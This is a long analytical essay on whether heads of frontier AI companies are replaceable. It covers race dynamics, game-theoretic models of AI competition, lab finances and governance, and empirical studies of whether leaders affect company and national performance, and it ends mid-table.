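# Are the heads of AI companies replaceable? Competition, individual judgment and the argument that someone else will build it

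## What does it mean to call the head of an AI company replaceable?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Their heads decide whether to train a stronger model, when to release it, how much to test it first and which customers to serve. Several say they have less choice than it seems, because a competitor would do whatever they declined to do. If they are right, they are replaceable, meaning that things would have turned out much the same had any one of them not acted. Replaceability is a matter of degree, and judging it requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened if a particular person or company had acted otherwise. The replacement excuse is the defense that someone else would have done the same thing anyway.

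Politicians make the same argument about whole countries. In remarks on September 8, 2026, reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. He was already describing a Chinese lead as the main danger in June, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). His reasoning has two premises, neither of them obvious: China will continue whatever America does, and falling behind China is worse than any harm that comes from continuing.

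The labs' own leaders reason similarly about one another. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI. According to Quartz, its uncomfortable thesis was that the prize is too big for anyone to trust the people in the race to slow it down. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee why he thinks the companies keep going. In the transcript at openparliament.ca, he first cited the reasoning "If we don't do it, somebody else will" and then the desire to make a great deal of money.

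### Who runs the labs

Five companies matter most here. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Alexandr Wang is chief AI officer at Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg founded. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* lists all three men in these roles in late November 2026.

In August, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and had led it, gave up the daily running of the lab to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over, but without the title of chief executive (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). He reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet.

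Elon Musk's lab, xAI, merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk announced another name, SpaceXSI, because President Trump wanted people to say "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

"The head of an AI company" covers different jobs. Altman and Amodei lead companies that do little besides AI, and they answer to boards. Kavukcuoglu and Wang work inside much larger firms, under people who could easily give the post to someone else. Musk runs the parent company himself.

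### Four claims in one sentence

When somebody says of one of these people that "if he didn't do it, someone else would," the sentence can mean any of the following:

1. The successor claim: another person in the same job would make the same choice.
2. The rival-company claim: if this company held back, another company would do the thing instead.
3. The rival-country claim: if this country's companies held back, another country's would do it instead.
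4. The excuse claim: the person who goes ahead is therefore excusable.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, though people switch between them without noticing. Suppose a lab is two years ahead of everyone else, and its board will dismiss any chief executive who refuses to release a finished model. The successor claim is true there, because replacing the chief executive would not change the outcome. Both claims about rivals are false for now, however, because no one else can build the model yet.

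Suppose a chief executive has scruples about a Pentagon contract and turns it down, though almost anyone else in the job would have signed it. A competitor signs it the following week. The successor claim is false and the rival-company claim is true. The rival-country claim is also false, because the Pentagon would not buy the system from a Chinese lab. Now suppose that a chief executive persuades Congress to outlaw a kind of training that any other would have fought to keep legal. Only the rival-country claim is true in this case, because a Chinese company can still do the training when American companies can't.

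As for the excuse claim, a person who had good grounds for thinking an act safe may be excused even if nobody else would have done it, and an act may be inexcusable even if many others were ready to do it. Whether facts about rivals ever excuse anyone is a question for moral philosophy that facts about competition alone cannot settle.

These distinctions apply to Bessent's remark, in which "we" means the United States. If China will not pause, that is a reason against a national pause, but a much weaker reason for a single company to continue. If one American lab stopped for six months while the others carried on, the country would lose its lead only if the lead depended on that lab. A chief executive who cites China to explain why his own company must press on has left out part of the argument, usually whether the other American labs could keep the country's lead without his.

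It is often hard to tell which rival a leader has in mind. In *How to think about the AI gods*, a summary of Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*, VandeHei (2026) described Amodei as a man who believes he is building the bomb and must get there before the reckless do, then admitted that the reckless might be China or Altman. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was more specific. On the day Bessent pointed to China, as Axios reported, Coxon said he was quitting because of a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, and that neither company was acting responsibly.

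VandeHei also offers limited evidence on the successor claim. In his telling, the three best-known leaders want different things. Amodei fears catastrophe, Altman is a salesman with boundless faith in scale, and Hassabis is a scientist who expected researchers and world leaders to govern the technology and is now in a race he never wanted. If three such different people end up doing roughly the same thing, the job may matter more than the person. But this is one journalist's summary of another's character sketches, and "roughly the same thing" could include substantial differences in what the three do.

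### Replaceable with respect to what?

A leader's decision can affect whether anyone builds a technology, who builds it, when, and how carefully. A leader may be entirely replaceable in one of these respects and hardly replaceable in another.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the pre-training of its next model by six weeks. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. If rivals are close behind, the delay will not affect whether the world gets models of that strength, but it does change when Anthropic has one. Someone who says the decision "made no difference" is overlooking this effect on timing.

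Private and public interests diverge most over who builds AI. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, argued in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay in Time, that it may matter little to most people if Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care very much. Some suspicion is therefore reasonable when a company's leader says it would be a disaster for a competitor to get there first. He may be right, but he would also lose a fortune if it happened.

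### Counting the harm

A little arithmetic makes the argument easier to inspect. Let H(own) be the harm to expect if the leader's own company does the thing, H(rival) the harm to expect if a rival does it instead, and p the chance that a rival steps in when the company holds back. Then

harm added by going ahead = H(own) − p × H(rival)

Set H(own) at 100, in whatever units one likes.

| Chance that a rival steps in (p) | H(rival) | Harm added by going ahead |
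|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 − 90 = 10 |
| 0.9 | 130 | 100 − 117 = −17 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 100 − 65 = 35 |

In the top row, the rival is no worse than the company and will very probably step in. Going ahead still adds harm, but only a tenth of what a naive count would attribute to the company. In the middle row, the rival is 30 percent more dangerous, so the company makes the world safer by going ahead. Safety-minded leaders have this case in mind when they say it is better for them to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. In the bottom row, the rival is just as dangerous but has only an even chance of stepping in, and going ahead is harmful again. With a rival 30 percent worse, p has to exceed 100/130, or about 77 percent, before going ahead reduces the harm. If p is one half, the rival has to be more than twice as dangerous as the company.

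The argument depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured, and the person estimating them usually has a stake in the answer. Grace compares AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that sprinting may break the ice, but that he can at least sprint more carefully than Bob. Bob can reason the same way. If each of two leaders puts his own harm at 100, the other's at 130 and p at 0.9, each gets 100 − 0.9 × 130 = −17 and goes ahead believing that he is reducing harm, though they cannot both be the more careful one.

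The value of p is just as doubtful. It rises quickly with the number of rivals. If five companies each have an independent 40 percent chance of stepping in, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will. But AI companies' decisions are not independent, because they watch each other closely and some may be racing only because the others are. People inside a race can also be badly wrong about p. According to VandeHei, Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard decided that America had to build the bomb or lose to Nazi Germany, which turned out to be nowhere near having one.

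The value of p can also change. Krueger told the Canadian committee that the chief executives wrongly assume nobody can defuse the race, when governments could do it by controlling access to computer chips. The evidence on China is mixed. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that after the biggest labs called for a slower pace in September 2026, the Chinese authorities dismissed their fears, as did President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. That fits what Bessent had said. Two months later, though, he was talking about a new US-China dialogue on "superintelligence", with shared testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Sharing testing methods falls far short of pausing, but opening talks with China implies that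 its conduct can change.

The formula also assumes that going ahead keeps the rival out. That is true of a contract with room for one supplier, but several labs train frontier models at the same time. Suppose the rival has a 90 percent chance of building the model if the company holds back and an 80 percent chance even if it goes ahead. Going ahead then keeps the rival out only one time in ten, and if the two harms simply add up, the sum is 100 − 0.1 × 130 = 87. The company loses most of the credit for displacing a worse rival. If its progress spurs the rival on, going ahead increases the expected harm from the rival instead of reducing it.

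Last comes the value of delay. A rival that steps in may need months to get there, and in those months researchers can improve safeguards and governments can agree on rules. Going ahead gives that time up, so its worth, D, belongs on the harm side:

harm added by going ahead = H(own) − p × H(rival) + D

In April 2026 Bessent put the American lead over China at three to six months, as Curtis reported in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. Suppose, for illustration, that each month of delay is worth 4 units. In the case that came to −17, three months of delay bring the total to −5, and going ahead still looks right, but six months bring it to +7, and going ahead looks wrong. The verdict in this case therefore depends on where the true lead falls within Bessent's range. D can also be negative, because sick people wait longer for any medicines AI would have helped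 to find, and a careful lab that waits may lose the position from which it hoped to influence the others.

### The structural view

All of this arithmetic starts from one decision-maker, while another tradition starts from the situation that person is in. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody does harm on purpose, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories direct attention to the person whose action most directly leads to the harm, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add structure, meaning the incentives and competitive setting that push even decent and competent people toward risky choices. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.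 Their working assumption is that in many situations one agent can behave differently without changing the level of risk much.

Their best example is a crash in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the whole unit. Different engineers under the same pressures might well have done the same.

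The example supports the structural view, but it also shows the limits of that view as a defense of people at the top. Part of the pressure on those engineers came from their own chief executive, so for them he was part of the structure. Like him, the head of a frontier lab faces pressure from competition and can pass some of it down to thousands of employees or decline to.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not need to conclude that nobody did wrong just because the incentives would have moved anyone. They are concerned with where to intervene, and they propose changing the incentives for everyone at once, through regulation and legal liability at home and through agreements abroad, where no authority stands above the countries. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as proof that rivals have done this before. However, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented under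 the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word "structural" sounds to him as though no particular person or organization is at fault.

They also limit the claim to "many situations". Whether running a frontier lab is one of them depends on the leader's discretion, meaning how far he can depart from what competition rewards before rivals overtake the company, investors stop funding it or the board replaces him.

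## How could competition take the choice away from a leader?

Suppose the head of a frontier lab decides to test a finished model for six more months before selling it. Nobody forbids this. Competition takes the choice away only if the delay would make him or the company lose something neither can bear to lose. Customers, investors, employees or governments could impose that loss. Competition also works more slowly through selection, which affects even leaders who feel no pressure.

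### Customers

Customers buy AI models largely for their abilities, and the ranking of models by ability changes often. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analyst's note on Anthropic, estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, has a half-life of six to twelve months.

Anthropic's revenue grew about 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and about 47 percent in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), attributed the slowdown to a period of weaker models, which users disliked while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. OpenAI also cut its prices aggressively, and its revenue rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the same quarter, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).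 Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its growth by about $600 million.

Even in that difficult quarter, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion, $5.4 billion more than the quarter before, while OpenAI added a little over $3 billion. PitchBook attributes this to switching costs, which persist while benchmark leads fade. Customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into their own software systems that they can't easily replace it with a rival that scores a few points higher. A lab with customers like these can fall behind for a while and keep most of them.

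### Investors and spending commitments

Labs order computing power years ahead and must pay for it whether or not they have a new model to sell. In its November 2, 2026, filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes them as spread over the next two decades. They equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Ordering too little is also expensive. Anthropic had to rent $5.0 billion of computing at short notice that quarter, at much higher prices, which was the main reason an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million.

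OpenAI depends on investors more directly. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its operating loss for the quarter topped $10.9 billion, which means it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any listing until 2027. Investors would be unlikely to pay that much for a company that planned to stop advancing. Altman's stated preference has already given way on a smaller matter, advertising. He had called ads in a chatbot "unsettling" and a last resort, but OpenAI began showing them in February 2026.

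Shareholders can add to the pressure on the head of a listed company. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before the sale, an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* had told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. Mowshowitz reads the October version of Anthropic's IPO filing as ruling out pacing, the deliberate slowing of capabilities, unless the whole industry does it. On his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop", that is, gets AI to do the research that produces the next AI.

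This is probably the strongest of the constraints, but leaders create much of it themselves. A chief executive who says in 2028 that he cannot afford to pause may be in that position because of contracts he signed in 2026. Competition gave him a reason to sign them, but he still chose how much of his future freedom to give up.

### Employees and governments

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and those who do can change jobs. They may want to work on the newest systems, with plenty of computing power and shares that rise in value, and a lab that slows down offers less of each. If they leave for a faster rival, they take their knowledge with them, so a lab that slows down alone falls behind both by slowing and by losing staff to its rival. Labs spend heavily to please their staff. Anthropic, for example, booked $2.0 billion in a single quarter for a program that matches employees'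 donations.

But the staff may not want speed. Coxon left Anthropic because it was racing. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing development because they believed no lab could slow down alone. They would presumably accept a slowdown that covered every lab, and some might prefer to work for a lab that slowed down first.

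Governments can punish a company as customers and as regulators. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for any lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. It also reports that the company warned investors that other customers might delay or drop their purchases. The filing also mentions possible "political backlash" over the company's views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

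Governments are rarely more hostile than that toward one of their own leading companies. Yet Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, so its leader could evidently afford to refuse this customer.

### Selection

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, that competition can produce profit-seeking behavior even if nobody seeks profit. In his example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has gas stations. An observer can predict that the travelers still driving the next day will be on that road, without knowing why anyone chose it. In the same way, firms that happen to do what is profitable will survive, and the others will go out of business.

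Suppose two labs start at the same size. One grows 47 percent a quarter, while the other is more careful, releases later and grows 20 percent. After a year the careful lab is less than half the size of the other, with less money for the computing its next model needs. If this happens several times, the labs at the front will be those that did not hold back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that whoever is prepared to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. Selection also affects who leads the labs, because someone who believes that nobody should build such models is unlikely to spend ten years rising to the head of a company that builds them.

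This is the best argument for replaceability because it does not depend on any leader feeling trapped. If one leader became more cautious, the only change would be which lab is ahead.

However, selection works well on thousands of travelers but much less reliably on five companies, several of which have rich parent companies and none of which has yet run out of money. Alchian also noted that survival depends on being better than one's actual competitors, so the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are slow. Selection therefore favors the least cautious lab without determining how cautious the labs are overall.

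Anthropic is an awkward case for both sides. It tells investors that its technology could be catastrophic for humanity, and it earns more than OpenAI. Someone who believes that competition weeds out cautious companies will answer that Anthropic was never cautious enough to fall behind. That may be true, but unless they can measure caution without looking at which company is ahead, their claim is true by definition.

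### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

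A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the top team leads by Δ. If it chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. The second team therefore compares

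overtaking: s − Δ

staying behind: s × (1 − e)

Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So the top team can afford a safety level of

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1

and this is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2, it works out as follows.

| Enmity (e) | Safety the top team can afford (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
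| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the top team tried for 0.6, the second team could overtake it at just under 0.4, which beats the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it would get by staying behind. If the top team chooses 0.4 instead, the second team gets 0.2 either way and has no reason to try to overtake.

Extra teams increase the danger here because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the paper's formula gives a 42 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 67 percent with five. But extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

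More surprisingly, the risk can rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams and the same numbers, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own; 33 percent if each knows only its own; and 42 percent if each knows both. But full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and the spread of capabilities are both small. Real labs publish their benchmark scores and try out one another's products, so they are probably closest to full knowledge.

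*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in such a position. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This fits the model, in which the second team is the one tempted to gamble, although no participant in the laboratory game had commitments on the scale of $895 billion.

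Competition doesn't decide everything in the model, because one of its two inputs, enmity between rivals, is an attitude. Halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Part of a leader's enmity is financial, since he loses money if a rival wins and his fortune is in his own company's shares. The rest depends on what he thinks of the rival, and people in the same job can differ about that.

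If the two teams differ in enmity, the e in the formula is the second team's, because that team decides whether to overtake. A leader who wishes everyone well cannot be more careful than one who hates his rivals if the team behind him has the same enmity in both cases. On this model, the heads of the labs just behind may matter more than the head of the leading lab.

### Two kinds of game

Axios describes the proposed slowdown as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits two different games. Here is what one lab gets in each game, where higher numbers are better.

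| What the labs do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This lab races, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| This lab holds back, the rival races | 1 | 1 |

In both games, holding back alone is the worst result for a lab, and holding back together beats racing together. The games differ only in the top two rows. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, so a promise to hold back is worthless unless somebody enforces it. In the assurance game, a lab does better by holding back if its rival does too. With these numbers, a leader should hold back whenever he thinks the rival is more likely than not to do so.

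The solution depends on which game the labs are in. A prisoner's dilemma calls for a government or a treaty, while in an assurance game, leaders who trust one another and can check what the others are doing may be able to coordinate by themselves. Altman's statement that pacing is "in everyone's interest" doesn't show which game they are in, because players in either would welcome a rule that bound them all.

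Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that the effect of competition on a leader's choice can depend on how dangerous the technology is. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate regardless of what they do. There is no danger while the best model stays within what that research can handle. Once it goes further, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and this risk stays the same or rises as the gap grows. The firms can "pace", which means keeping level with safety research, or "race", which means developing as fast as they can.

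If the risk is low, steady pacing cannot last, because either firm would gain by breaking away. If the risk is high, constant racing is unstable, because a leading firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, which is in effect an assurance game. In one of the paper's worked cases, a leading firm that slows down while its rival races gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing, so it races. By the same formulas, two firms that start level and pace together would each get 0.40, but they would give up this 16 percent gain because neither wants to risk the 1.5 percent loss.

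In this model, pacing can break down in the middle range if firms can hide their newest systems for long enough, because a firm that cheats builds up a lead before anyone notices. Armstrong and colleagues seem to find that secrecy helps, but their teams choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can do nothing with that knowledge except gamble. Firms that can respond to each other can use such knowledge to catch cheating.

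Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit. They add in a footnote that firms that also counted the harm to society would race in fewer circumstances. So the leader's values can matter here too, at least if he can act on them.

### Racing without a race

Katja Grace grants that the labs are racing, but doubts that they are in a situation that rewards it. On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, she writes that people can play chess as hard as they like at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She compares AI developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies get one, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Her main reason for doubt, which she had already given in Time, is that the AI may be the winner, whereas in an ordinary arms race one of the competitors can win.

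Speed also has a downside for the racers themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if developers replace each generation of models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use that generation for safety work, and so know less about safety at every level of capability.

If Grace is right, the leaders' argument is much weaker. A leader who slowed down would be giving up a prize that may not exist. He would also have no reason to assume that his rivals can't be persuaded to change course, because someone could point out their mistake.

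A company can have a real incentive to race even when the race is a disaster for everyone else. Nolan reported that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Spread over ten years, say, that is a risk of roughly 1 to 3 percent a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, steady pacing fails whenever the effective yearly risk is smaller than the extra yearly profit growth that both firms get from racing. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in one disappointing quarter. Revenue is not profit, and nobody knows how much of that growth a company would lose by slowing down, but the extra growth from racing could easily exceed 3 percent a year. If it does, a company that counts human extinction only as the end of its earnings would have a financial reason to race.

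I find this reply convincing about companies and much less so about the people who run them.

When both firms earn more by racing, neither is forcing the other to race, and a leader who races is choosing the profits. If he counts other people's deaths as worse than lost income, as he is free to do, a far smaller risk would be enough to make him prefer pacing.

In an assurance game, a leader who expects his rival to race is right to race, even if the rival is racing only because he expects the leader to. Grace's mistaken chess players can similarly create a real contest for one another by sitting down at the board. They could also end the contest, but none of them could do so alone.

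### What gives a leader more room

A company's lead over its rivals is the most direct source of discretion for its head. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, the level of safety that the top team can maintain grows in proportion to its lead, and a team whose lead is at least as large as its rival's enmity can be completely safe. Real leads are measured in months, so this discretion is limited.

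Large cash reserves also make it easier for a company to survive a delay. On September 30 Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and its operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion. At that rate it could have covered its expenses for two years without any revenue, and its listing has since raised about $79 billion more. The commitments will increase its expenses, but a delay of a few months seems very unlikely to ruin the company. OpenAI, with its quarterly loss of $10.9 billion, could less easily absorb a delay. Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue, so their labs don't depend on outside investors. SpaceX, the parent of Musk's lab, raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to CBS News.

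Leaders also differ in how easily they can be dismissed. Zuckerberg's Meta shares carry ten votes each and give him a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot vote him out. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, and an earlier nonprofit board removed Altman in 2023, though he returned within days.

Anthropic combines both kinds of control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and generally elect and remove a majority of the board. On other matters that go to shareholders, a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes. The law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people it affects, which gives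 directors some legal protection if they turn down profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors would discount the stock because of this.

Trustees who can replace the board are a check on the chief executive, while a majority of the votes protects a founder from everyone else. At Anthropic the founders seem to have more power than the trust because, as Mowshowitz notes, they can overrule it if the employees join them. That makes Amodei difficult to remove, and so less replaceable than a chief executive whom investors can dismiss.

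Voting control helps a leader only against pressure from inside the company, because it cannot bring back customers or slow down a rival. But inside pressure was supposed to be a large part of what takes the choice away from a leader. If Anthropic's founders decline to slow down alone, they can cite OpenAI or China as the reason, but they will find it harder to cite their shareholders.

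## What happens when a leader is actually replaced?

Some founders hold so many votes that they may never be replaced. Other leaders do lose their jobs, and what happens next tests the claim that anyone else in the post would have made the same choices. Comparing a company before and after it changes its chief executive can mislead, because boards tend to dismiss leaders when things are already going badly. Suppose a company has one terrible year through bad luck, the board fires the chief executive, and profits return to normal. The successor will seem to have caused the recovery, even without having done anything.

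The bias can also run the other way. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) studied startups backed by venture capital. In a simple comparison, the startups that replaced their founders did worse. Ewens and Marx then looked at 14 US states that had changed their laws on non-compete agreements. These changes affected how many outside executives were free to take a new job, but had nothing to do with how well any particular startup was doing. When Ewens and Marx used the changes to isolate the effect of replacement, the result reversed, and replacing the founder seemed to improve performance.

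### When chance removes the leader

Leaders' deaths are closer to random than dismissals by a board. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, gathered data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 assassinations, since a bad economy might provoke an assassin, and kept deaths from illness and accident. In 57 cases they could compare economic growth in the five years before and after the death.

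Growth fluctuates anyway, so they asked whether it changed more than usual when a leader died. In their model,

variance of the change in growth = 2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

Here σ² is the ordinary variance of a country's yearly growth, and T is the five years on each side. θ is the extra growth from a leader who is one standard deviation better. ρ is the correlation between one leader and the next, which equals 1 if every successor is a copy of his predecessor.

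The actual variance was 31 percent larger than the first term alone. If successors resemble their predecessors only by chance, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make a country about 16 percent richer after a decade. The second term is zero if leaders have no influence (θ = 0) or if they are all alike (ρ = 1). The successor claim would be true in either case, so the result counts against both versions.

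But the effect appears only among autocrats, for whom the estimate rises to 2.1 points a year. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The effect was especially strong in autocracies without political parties or a legislature. China's growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterward, though one such case could be a coincidence. Showing that leaders matter in general is also much easier than identifying which ones did. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found few that they could distinguish statistically from zero.

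For companies, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, studied illness instead of death by matching 12,753 Danish firms with hospital records from 1996 to 2012. When a chief executive spent ten days in hospital, the firm's operating profitability fell by half a percentage point, or 5.8 percent of its average. Hospital patients usually miss far more work than the stay itself, which may help explain why the effect was so large. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital were absent for 39 days that year, against seven for those with no stay. The effect was about half as large for other senior managers. It also held for illnesses that stress does not cause, so poor company performance was probably not what made the executives ill.

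If a company does worse while its chief executive is in hospital, that is good evidence that it needs somebody in charge. It is weaker evidence that the company needs that particular person, because the executive was absent, not replaced. Two equally able executives might make identical decisions, and the company might still suffer whenever either was away.

Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide came closer to testing the successor claim in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), a study of nearly 1,500 founder deaths. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the deaths came from a sample of 73,000 Norwegian firms started between 1999 and 2015, and a founder was anyone who owned at least 10 percent at the start. Small startups often closed after a founder died. In larger ones, sales fell by about 60 percent on average, and the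 damage lasted.

Any sudden death is disruptive, so Becker and Hvide also compared the deaths of founders who were chief executives with the deaths of hired chief executives. The founders' deaths did much more harm, which suggests the founders had something their successors lacked.

Young companies struggle to replace early employees as well as founders. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) found in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* that the death of an employee who had joined an American startup in its first year reduced the company's revenue and employment for at least ten years. The death of a later recruit had only a small, temporary effect.

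Among listed companies the pattern can reverse. Becker and Hvide cite research finding that share prices fell on average when a chief executive died but rose when the chief executive was also the founder. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) likewise found in *Good and Bad CEOs* that the deaths of old chief executives tend to increase company value, and concluded that many chief executives reduce it. These findings don't support the successor claim, because a successor who does much better than the previous leader is still not a copy of that leader.

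### How much of the difference is luck?

Chance events are rare, so other researchers have studied ordinary careers. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed top managers from one company to another. If a manager borrows heavily at both firms, the habit is probably his own. The study found such personal styles in investment, finance and how managers organized their companies. However, boards do not hire at random. A board that wants to cut costs will look for a known cost-cutter, and costs might have fallen under anyone it hired for that purpose.

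A third approach divides the differences in companies' profits by cause. Researchers first remove what they can attribute to the year, the industry and the firm, then credit the chief executive with any remaining difference that coincides with his time in the job. This "CEO effect" is usually about 15 percent of the total variation in profits.

In 2014 Markus Fitza objected that the method attributes the effects of luck to chief executives. He ran the same analysis with random numbers in place of the real profits. Chief executives had no influence on these numbers, yet the analysis still produced a CEO effect of 13.3 percent, compared with 17.7 percent in the real data. He estimated that only 3.9 to 5.0 percent was clearly more than chance.

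In *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, Quigley and Graffin (2017) repeated the exercise and then tried two methods that account for this problem.

| Method | CEO effect, real profits | CEO effect, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's original analysis | 17.7% | 13.3% |
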